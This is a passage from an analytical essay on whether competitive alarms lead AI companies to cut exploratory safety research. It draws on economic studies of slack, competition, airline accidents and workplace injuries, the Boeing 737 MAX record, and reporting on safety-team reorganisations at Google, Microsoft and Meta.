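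The results fit the model. During breaks, the number of new projects in affected cities rose by up to 45 percent. Agrawal and colleagues sorted projects into 15 groups by money raised and found that breaks brought more projects in the lowest group and the highest ones, but fewer just above the lowest. Breaks at top engineering schools coincided with more technology projects but not more art projects, while the reverse was true at art and design schools. Unplanned snow closures also brought more projects, which makes it less likely that the increase came from people saving their launches for a holiday.

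Projects launched during breaks were also more complex, and complex projects were more likely to have teams. Agrawal and colleagues think this is because people were free at the same time and in unbroken stretches. If an AI company lends out one safety researcher in March and another in April, a joint experiment may stall for both months even though only one person is away at a time. In an earlier version of the paper, they also suggested that spare time helps with dull tasks such as planning and administration. A safety researcher with a promising idea still has to prepare data and get the code to run.

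These were mostly small ventures, not research programs in large companies, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't observe how many hours anyone worked. But if spare time adds both very weak and very strong projects, a company that loses spare time should have fewer of both.

### A worked example with 100 units of compute

Commitments usually take up most of a company's compute, so a small rise in them can take a large part of what is left. For example, a company with 100 units of compute might commit 85 to serving users, training its main models and testing those models for release, leaving 15 discretionary. If a rival then releases a better model and the company's leaders raise commitments to 93 units, commitments grow by about 9 percent, while discretionary compute drops from 15 units to 7, or by 53 percent.

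Suppose safety work tied to releases used 3 of the committed units, and a faster release schedule raises this to 5. Suppose also that exploratory safety research used 2 of the discretionary units, and leaders cut all discretionary work by the same percentage.

| Use of compute | Before | During the crisis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users and training main models | 82 | 88 | +7% |
| Release-bound safety work | 3 | 5 | +67% |
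| Exploratory safety research | 2 | 0.9 | −53% |
| Other discretionary work | 13 | 6.1 | −53% |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Total safety compute has risen from 5 units to 5.9, or by almost a fifth. The company could truthfully announce that it was devoting more compute to safety than ever, even though its exploratory safety researchers had lost half their compute.

The proportional cut is an assumption. Leaders could protect the 2 units for safety research and cut other experiments from 13 units to 5. They could also end exploratory safety research altogether and still need 6 more units from elsewhere. If the company had started with a larger reserve of 30 discretionary units, the same 8-unit rise in commitments would have cut that reserve by 27 percent.

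Researchers may not get their chips back even if the company's growth could quickly make up the loss. If capacity grew steadily at the rate that Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI in 2025, it would increase by 8 percent in about 19 days. In practice, capacity arrives in large blocks, and leaders may have promised a block to a product or a training run long before it is ready. A crisis also tends to make the company's plans for its next model more ambitious. Whether the researchers get their chips back then depends on a new decision that leaders make while the rival is still ahead.

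### Rich in money, short of chips

A company can raise billions of dollars and still be unable to spare a few chips for safety research, partly because much of the money isn't slack. Lewis counts cash as slack only if the company has no specific, foreseeable use for it, and money raised to pay for next year's data center already has a use.

Even uncommitted money takes time to turn into computing power. Somebody has to make the chips, install them in a data center and supply enough electricity. Renting capacity is faster, but only if a supplier has some to spare, and rivals may want it too. A code red can end before newly ordered chips arrive, so the company has to respond to its rival with the chips it already has. This could explain why compute stayed scarce at OpenAI for years, as Brockman said it had, even while the company bought large amounts of it.

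People can be just as hard to get at short notice. Deschaintre and Bernier-Khedache also studied a pipeline maintenance company that planned to hire 200 workers ahead of expected contracts. Its head of human resources said a temporary worker couldn't replace a retiring welder with years of experience. The company was turning down orders for lack of staff, but site managers resisted hiring early because they were judged mostly on short-term costs. A safety team that loses an experienced researcher during a crisis may also have to wait for a replacement, whatever its budget.

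Malen tested whether spare staff and equipment matter separately from money, using data on 2,231 American manufacturers from 2000 to 2014. After years when they had more employees than usual relative to sales, companies spent a larger share of sales on R&D. A typical increase in spare staff went with a rise in R&D of about 0.2 percentage points of sales in companies with little financial slack, and about 0.6 points in companies with a lot. Median R&D spending was 6.9 percent of sales. The pattern for spare equipment was similar but weaker. Money and other spare resources seem to work best together, and cash is a poor guide to how much research a company can support.

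Malen divided staff, equipment and R&D spending by sales, so a lasting fall in sales would make a company appear to have more spare staff and more R&D, even if it had changed neither. Malen also left out companies whose R&D spending was more than half their sales, a group that could include a young AI company.

### The case for less slack

Some economists see slack as waste. McDonald cites Michael Jensen's argument that managers with plenty of resources become less vigilant and approve "pet projects" that help a person or department but not the company. Agrawal and colleagues describe related research in which slack makes bad projects harder to abandon, and companies with few resources do better because they choose more carefully.

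Spare resources can keep a promising project alive until it has had a fair trial, but they also keep hopeless projects going. Exploratory safety research could be especially prone to this problem, because no customer complains if an alignment project goes nowhere, and a researcher can always say that the results will matter for a future model. A shortage forces someone to rank the projects, and the team might produce more useful work with 10 experiments than with 20.

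But a shortage improves research only if the people ranking projects can tell good ones from bad ones and want to keep the good ones. During a code red, executives are more likely to ask which projects can help with the next release. They may then keep a weak project with an obvious link to the product and cut an excellent one on the behavior of future models.

Kickstarter added discipline without taking away anyone's time. In May 2012, after several well-funded projects delivered late or not at all, it began to require more from people launching design and technology projects, including information about their experience and, for hardware, a working prototype and a manufacturing plan. Agrawal and colleagues found that after the change, the share of these projects with funding goals above $30,000 rose during college breaks relative to other categories, as did the use of teams. Funding goals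 are an imperfect measure of ambition, but the stricter rules evidently didn't drive ambitious projects away.

An AI company could likewise ask its safety researchers for a clear hypothesis and early evidence that a method works, and give the chips from rejected projects to better ones. If the chips go to the chatbot instead, the company may have ended some weak research, but it has also left fewer chips for good research.

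## What happened to research and safety in other industries under pressure?

AI companies have declared too few code reds to analyze statistically. Other industries have faced strong rivals and tight budgets for decades, and economists have measured how their patents, scientific papers, accidents and injuries changed under pressure.

### Level rivals and laggards

Competition's effect on innovation seems to depend on how far apart the competitors are. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) followed British firms over time and measured innovation by the patents they obtained in the United States. They found that as competition in an industry increased, innovation rose at first and then fell, forming an inverted U.

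In this explanation, a company's gain from innovating is the profit it would make with the innovation minus the profit it already makes. Suppose two companies have equally good technology. Under mild competition, each earns $40 million a year and a clear leader would earn $60 million, so pulling ahead is worth $20 million a year. Under fierce competition, price cuts leave each with only $10 million while they are level, but a clear leader can still earn $60 million, so pulling ahead is worth $50 million.

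Now suppose one company is behind, earns nothing and can at best catch up. Catching up is worth $40 million under mild competition but only $10 million under fierce competition, so fierce competition gives the company less reason to try.

The overall pattern is a curve because competition also changes how many industries have level rivals. Where competition is weak, rivals have little reason to break away from one another, so many industries stay level and a bit more competition gets them to innovate. Where competition is already strong, one firm has usually pulled ahead, and more competition mainly discourages those left behind from innovating. The data also fit the model's predictions that the gap between leaders and followers widens as competition increases and that the curve is steeper in industries where rivals are close.

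The leading AI companies are close enough that one good release from Google could alarm OpenAI. The model therefore predicts that a competitive shock will make them innovate more, while a company far behind might give up. But in this model, as in March's model of competition for first place, the leading companies have little reason to expand exploratory safety research. Patents are also a poor measure of exploration, because a company can patent a small improvement to a product it already sells.

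### Chinese imports in America and Europe

China's rise as a manufacturer put some Western industries under far more pressure than others, which let economists compare them. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. After allowing for other shifts in patenting between industries, it found that patenting fell in industries more exposed to Chinese imports. Sales, profits and R&D spending fell too.

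Autor and colleagues also found that the loss of patents was larger in companies that had been less profitable and less capital-intensive to begin with. This fits the prediction about laggards if weak profits are a sign that a company was already behind, but it might only mean that companies with thin profits had less to spend. In a 2016 version of the paper, they concluded that companies mainly responded to the imports by scaling back their operations worldwide. Research shrank along with everything else, so the loss of patents isn't evidence that managers singled research out.

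Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) reported the opposite for Europe in *Trade Induced Technical Change*. They measured patents, the adoption of information technology and productivity in 12 countries between 1996 and 2007. To separate the effect of imports from other causes, they looked at products on which Europe removed its import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The companies most exposed to Chinese imports innovated more, even though jobs and profits fell. This innovation and the growth of more advanced firms at the expense of others together accounted for about 15 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007.

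The finding on patents has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2021), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found several coding errors in an important check of the patent results. After correcting them, they found no statistically significant relationship between Chinese competition and patents. In other estimates, Bloom and colleagues had added one to every company's patent count before taking logs, because zero has no logarithm. This makes a rise from 0 patents to 1 look as large as a rise from 10 to 21, which Campbell and Mau argue biases the results.

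Bloom and colleagues replied in 2021 that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. That is a fair defense of the paper as a whole, but the criticized result, on patents, matters most here because a company that installs new software or raises its productivity may be engaged only in exploitation.

Bloom and colleagues explained their findings with a "trapped factor" model. Some of a company's resources, such as engineers who know its machines, are hard to move elsewhere. When cheap imports make the old product unprofitable, those engineers have less to do, so the company gives up less by having them design something new. A code red has the reverse effect on an AI company's chips and researchers. The chatbot is still worth a great deal, and leaders want more of both for it, so the company gives up more by using them for exploratory research. Even if the European result were secure,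 this explanation would give little reason to expect the same at an AI company.

### Research that rivals can use

Competition can also make research less attractive because rivals can use the results. Companies often publish their research in scientific journals and usually can't patent it, according to the American Economic Association's summary of work by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer.

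Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 papers that American public companies published between 1980 and 2015, and the patents that cited them. They treated a citation as a sign that the patent's owner had used the research in an invention. Companies published more when they used the research themselves and less when rivals used it.

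Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but citations by rivals grew faster. In a 2020 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues suggested that this might be related to a long decline in research relative to development at large companies. They were right to be cautious, because when these companies or AI companies publish fewer papers, they may be doing less research or keeping more of it secret.

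Arora and colleagues' argument applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably would improve any company's product, so a threatened company has a reason to keep it secret. A company that invents a method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers may lose few customers if rivals adopt it, and might benefit if the method prevents an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. If Arora and colleagues are right about companies' motives, competition should first reduce publication of the safety work with the most commercial value.

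### Airline profits and accidents

Airline safety has left a better record than corporate research, because accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next. The data covered 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, though not every airline operated throughout. Rose modeled accidents as rare random events:

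expected accidents = departures × accident rate

Airlines with higher operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) had lower accident rates, after accounting for flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan operations, and the year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, went with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

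This main estimate is barely statistically significant, even by a loose standard. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. That makes it less likely that the result is explained by some airlines having good managers who both made money and prevented accidents.

Smaller airlines seemed to account for most of the effect. Among the 15 smallest, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. Among the six largest, including American, Delta and United, profits had no clear effect. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be confident that the groups differed, so she also used reports of incidents. These are hazards that did not end in serious injury or major damage. The incident reports showed a stronger link for small and midsize airlines. Among large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents,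 but airlines supplied some of the reports, and a careful airline may report more.

The study's main weakness is that Rose had no adequate data on what airlines spent on safety, so she could only infer that lower profits led to less maintenance or training. Rose offered several reasons why large airlines might differ from small ones, including easier access to money and closer attention from the safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If regulation is the reason, the small airlines are the better comparison for exploratory safety research, because AI companies decide for themselves how much of that research to do.

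### Debt, earnings targets and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined the same question across many industries by matching US government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to their owners' finances. When a company's debt relative to its assets was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries than average the next year. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the figure was 6.5 percent. Injuries had no relation to debt in the same year or in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

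However, debt and injuries can be linked without one causing the other. Heavy machinery makes a factory dangerous, and it is also good collateral for a loan. Bad managers can both cause injuries and waste money. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday for bringing profits home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow reduces injuries by about 8 to 12 percent.

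Each event affected different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. But Cohn and Wardlaw could not rule out other explanations, and they had no direct measure of safety spending because most companies don't track it. An earlier study they discuss found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but they point out that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

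They think safety spending is an easy target because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure, much as March argued about exploration. If a company doesn't replace a worn part, the part may hold for years anyway, and then nobody can tell whether replacing it would have prevented an injury. The same pressure can leave other kinds of investment intact. In a 2002 version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms under more pressure from debt might innovate more, especially where competition was weak, and their patent data fitted the prediction. A company under such pressure could therefore innovate more while becoming less safe.

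Managers may also cut safety to reach a target when money isn't short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them, since companies that barely reach a forecast are the most likely to have strained to do so. The sample covered 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to Caskey and Ozel's article *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017, reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers). Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in years when a company met or just beat the forecast. About one worker in 24 was injured in those cases, compared with one in 27 elsewhere, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*.

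The higher injury rates coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training. Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure from how profits compared with forecasts, but a company could land just above a forecast by chance. A rush of orders could also raise workloads, injuries and profits, even if no one was trying to meet the forecast.

Airline data also suggest that accidents are more likely when a company is close to its profit target. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10 percent that an airline was above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely, according to the BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident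 rates*. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that lower profits go with more accidents at all profit levels. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target.

A benchmark score that a rival has just passed is also a target within reach. If the findings of Madsen and of Caskey and Ozel are right, an AI company slightly behind its rival may be more tempted to neglect safety than one far behind.

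### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's response to a rival in 2011 is unusually well documented. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, regulators, airlines and others, and published its account in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of an existing plane with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on its competing plane, the 737. He preferred to build a new small airplane, which might be ready toward the end of the decade. That spring, according to New York Times reporting that the committee cites, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say a large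 order for Airbus planes was close. American had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years.

Boeing changed its plans. In July American Airlines announced an order for 260 Airbus planes and pledged to buy 100 Boeing 737s with new engines. By the end of August Boeing had launched that plane, the 737 MAX, with commitments for 496 of them. One industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and an entirely new airplane about $10 billion.

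In March's terms, Boeing gave up an exploratory project and refined a product it already knew how to build. The timing fits a competitive shock, since the decision reversed what Albaugh had said seven months earlier. The decision also seemed sensible, because airlines wanted fuel savings soon and a new airplane would have taken years longer.

Boeing then aimed to keep the plane close to the old 737, partly so that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. The new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. According to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function. Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In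 October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The committee also documented cost and schedule pressure during development. In 2012 Boeing cut one kind of testing of the plane's electronics by 2,000 hours to save money, and considered cutting engineering simulator work by 8,000 hours. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for an additional airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have made simulator training a requirement. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" and said the aim was to be careful with time while still being thorough.

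If Boeing's cuts are a guide, a company in a hurry won't necessarily protect even release-bound safety work, such as the tests it needs for a launch. It may do less testing, or design the product to need less.

In its report on the Boeing crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure as one of five themes and traced it to competition with Airbus. The others were faulty design assumptions, concealment of information, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. Democratic staff wrote the report, and committee Republicans called it partisan, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

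Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in less than five months, the regulations needed fixing. Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully with the inquiry, had been working to strengthen its safety culture, and had adopted many recommendations from outside reviews.

The records are strong evidence that Airbus's plane led Boeing to drop its new airplane, but weaker evidence that competition caused the later safety failures, because Boeing had other reasons to save money. Current and former employees told the committee that financial goals had been displacing engineering ones since a merger in 1997. The committee also found similar flaws in the certification of an earlier Boeing plane, the 787. Boeing could have paid for 2,000 hours of testing many times over. From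 2013 to 2019, it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends, according to an economist whose work the committee cites.

### From shrinking manufacturers to growing AI companies

AI companies that raise billions of dollars have little in common with an indebted factory or a manufacturer losing customers to imports, but a study of American metal mines gives a reason to doubt that their growth will protect safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used short-term changes in world metal prices to see how mines behave when their product suddenly becomes more valuable. Injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices went up. Shocks that gave the mines more cash without raising the value of their metal lowered injuries.

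Money does help safety, then, but in a boom the higher value of production outweighs that effect. When metal is expensive, a mine loses more in sales for each hour miners spend on safety instead of digging. An AI company faces a similar tradeoff during a code red, when any engineering time or chips used for exploratory research are unavailable for the chatbot. Of these studies, the one on mines probably best describes the situation of a fast-growing AI company.

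Injuries depend mostly on known precautions such as maintenance, training and safer equipment. The nearest equivalents at an AI company are pre-release tests and safeguards. Exploratory safety research is more like inventing a new precaution, and none of the studies of accidents and injuries measured that kind of research. Patents and scientific papers come closer to measuring it, but they mostly record work that a company hoped to use in its products.

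Exploratory research should be easier to cut than maintenance or training because the consequences take longer to appear. A mine that neglects its equipment will soon have injured workers and may face an inspection. This is an argument from incentives, and confirming it would require measuring the cuts.

Most of these pressures also lasted much longer than a code red. Chinese imports grew over many years, and Boeing worked on the MAX for more than five years before regulators certified it. A code red that lasts only a few weeks might end before anyone reassigns a researcher or cancels an experiment. Several code reds in a row would be more like the pressure at Boeing.

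The effects in these studies are also modest, typically about 5 to 15 percent. Economists could detect them only because they had thousands of workplaces or decades of flights to compare. A 10 percent cut to a team of 40 safety researchers would be four people, which outsiders couldn't distinguish from ordinary turnover.

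## What did competitive alarms change at Google, Microsoft and Meta?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta all reorganized teams that study or limit the harms of AI. Few of these changes directly involved exploratory safety research. Most affected product review (checking a product for likely harms before launch), AI ethics (studying problems such as bias and misinformation) or basic research with no particular safety aim. The changes are better evidence on whether leaders facing a competitive threat move staff and loosen checks than on what happens to alignment research.

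### Google's code red

ChatGPT threatened Google's digital advertising business, which brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue. People who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only a small number of people use it.

Within a month of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a code red. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had upended the work of many groups to respond to the threat. Google reassigned teams from its research department, Trust and Safety (which handles harmful content and product misuse), and other departments to help develop and release AI products until a company conference expected in May 2023.

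Google's reassignments fit the claim better than most of what followed at the three companies. They came within weeks, were explicitly a response to ChatGPT, and moved people from research and safety jobs to product work for about five months. But Grant and Metz did not report how many people moved or what they stopped doing. Google's researchers worked on far more than safety, and Trust and Safety staff mostly handle problems in products that people already use. The reassignments could have interrupted exploratory safety research, but the story does not show that they did.

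Google also tried to speed up its reviews. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, according to a New York Times story republished by Deccan Herald. An internal slide presentation cited in the story showed that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. A version in Khaleej Times describes a fast-track "Green Lane" process, which pushed the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI products more quickly. Google would also find ways for development teams to conduct their own reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

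Google's planned standard depended on the product. For a chatbot in its search engine, it gave priority to getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them, for example by blocking certain words. These plans, which come from slides, don't show how much time reviewers lost or whether a slower review would have caught any particular fault.

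The Green Lane affected safety work on products headed for release. Google may well have done more of this work in total, but with less time for each product. Boeing similarly cut some testing when it rushed to respond to Airbus.

Google's spokesperson, Lily Lin, said at the time that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. In 2025 Pichai said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later, as Goldman reported. On this account, Google had good reasons to hold back but launched sooner because of a rival's release.

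Some of the pressure on reviewers predated ChatGPT. *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) reports that engineers had for years been sending memos about adding chat to search, and that some were frustrated that fear of bad publicity kept new technology from becoming a product. Google was also cutting about 12,000 jobs in January 2023 as the economy slowed. The Green Lane may have met an old demand that the code red made easier to grant.

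Two prominent critics disagreed about how much influence Google's ethics staff had to lose. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, told the newspaper that the people warning of harms had never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said. She thought Google had been slow to release AI tools because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation, and that a threat to its core business might now give it one. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, expected companies like Google to increasingly sideline ethicists as they rushed to catch up with OpenAI.

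### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

On April 20, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged its two main AI research groups: Google Brain, which it had built in-house, and DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014 and largely left alone. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Pichai said the new unit, Google DeepMind, would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

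The merger mainly affected basic research. Google's remaining research organization would continue working on responsible AI, privacy, health, climate and quantum computing, according to Fortune (2023). That left many of the people who studied AI's social harms in a different unit from the people building the most important models. DeepMind also had alignment researchers, but the announcement did not indicate whether they would gain or lose from the merger. Meanwhile, workers were complaining that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

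DeepMind had begun to lose its independence before ChatGPT, which probably sped up the change. Its leaders tried and failed to get more autonomy from Google in 2021, according to TIME, though TIME attributes Google's tighter control to a heated AI race. By 2024 the pressure on DeepMind was causing fatigue, two people told Bloomberg, as reported in PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he was learning more about launching products.

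### Tighter rules on publishing

Google's researchers also lost some of their freedom to publish. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that they would share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post article that May, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. The article quotes a former researcher who described a move from "peacetime" to "wartime". Brian Kihoon Lee, a Google Brain researcher laid off that January, explained in a blog post that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that in wartime a company also cares how much of that growth goes to its competitors.

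Lee's explanation fits Arora and colleagues' finding that companies publish less when rivals use their research. Lee had also recently worked there, so the link to competition doesn't rest only on timing. Pichai replied that moving faster did not mean cutting corners.

DeepMind tightened its publication rules further, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

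The embargo applied to commercially valuable research, so it should not have affected most alignment papers. But the Financial Times also described two disputed papers relevant to safety. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a study showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind also reportedly blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy.

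If the employees are right, competition can limit the publication of safety findings even when nobody intends to restrict safety research. A comparison of how often two companies' models give dangerous answers is useful to the public, but it also advertises the company that does better. In both cases, though, the researchers had already done the work, so the disputes are evidence about freedom to publish, not about how many people or how much compute safety research received. The 2025 rules also came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so they were part of a long rivalry rather than a response to a single product.

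### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In 2026 Google was behind again, this time mostly in software that writes code. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release deadlines, and that three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding enough. Google had already formed a special coding team, and *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up* (Woo) reports that it revamped the team as it struggled to catch up with Anthropic.

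Google put John Jumper on that team, according to Turing Post. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He left for Anthropic within months. Moving a leading scientist to a project meant to match a rival's product is a clear shift from exploration to exploitation, but Jumper's field was basic science, not AI safety.

On August 5 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). About three weeks later, news emerged that in early September Google would also move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the organization that handles lobbying and public policy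 (DIGITIMES, 2026, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*).

The AI responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that moving the team out of DeepMind would weaken its independence and narrow its view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. These details come from *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which took them from a Wall Street Journal story based partly on the internal email announcing the change. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (Blueprint for Free Speech) also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

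These fears are reasonable, but both are predictions that staff made before the new arrangement had started. A tester who works alongside the people training a model may hear about a new ability weeks before a formal evaluation, and can ask for an extra test while there is still time to act on the result. A tester whose managers also deal with governments might feel pressure to describe a bad result gently.

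Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. That could be true, since 90 people in one laboratory may have little influence on the many Google products built elsewhere. In 2024, however, Google's *Building for our AI future* said that Responsible AI teams were moving in the other direction, from Google Research to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". By that reasoning, taking a team out of DeepMind has a drawback, even if the benefits turn out to be larger.

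Global affairs had also housed an earlier group with a similar purpose, the Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against Google's AI principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, citing four people familiar with the changes, reports that the team lost its leader and was restructured in early 2024. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

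Much of the responsibility team's work is tied to releases. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that Google would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability unless it had suitable safeguards (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). The weapons tests help determine whether a model has reached that level. The research on chatbots' psychological effects is closer to exploratory work, because it may take years and isn't obviously needed for any one launch.

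Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that other safety teams working on model behavior, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind. The article is a brief, unsigned summary, so it is weak support for an important detail. If it is correct, the staff whose work most resembles alignment research did not move, and the team that did move initially kept its people and compute.

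The evidence linking this move to competition is circumstantial. The staff's reported objections were about independence and access, not a rival. Outside commentators connected the leadership change to Google's weakness in coding, but Google did not attribute it to any delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message from Pichai and Hassabis published by Google, Pichai told employees that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is badly underperforming, the company usually responds with a huge reorganization and reallocates compute and priorities. Falling behind could therefore plausibly have set off the reorganization, but that doesn't explain why Google moved this particular team.

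Safety staff were also leaving DeepMind for reasons other than the AI race. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on its AI safety team, resigned in June 2026, citing a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

At Microsoft, the pressure came from the opportunity to put OpenAI's models into search and office software before Google could respond. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. The team worked on ethics and product review, not alignment research.

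The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to Platformer, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team after the reorganization that Microsoft's top leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said the pressure remained the same.

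Montgomery's remarks are unusually direct evidence that speed mattered, because they came from a manager involved in the decision rather than a critic. But most of the team had gone by October, a month before ChatGPT came out and two months before Google's code red, and no rival had just overtaken Microsoft. The case suggests that a company can shrink its ethics staff to exploit a lead as well as to regain one, so such cuts may not require a competitive shock.

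Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. In May 2023 it put the total at nearly 350, just over a third of them full time. The loss of seven people was small in comparison, but former members told Platformer that the team's job had been to turn general principles into product changes, and more staff elsewhere wouldn't necessarily replace that work. Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, had told The Philadelphia Inquirer in January that the company worked with OpenAI to build extra safeguards into products that used OpenAI's models. That is safety work tied to product releases, which is consistent with Microsoft adding staff close to its products while closing a separate ethics team.

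### Meta, from chatbots to superintelligence

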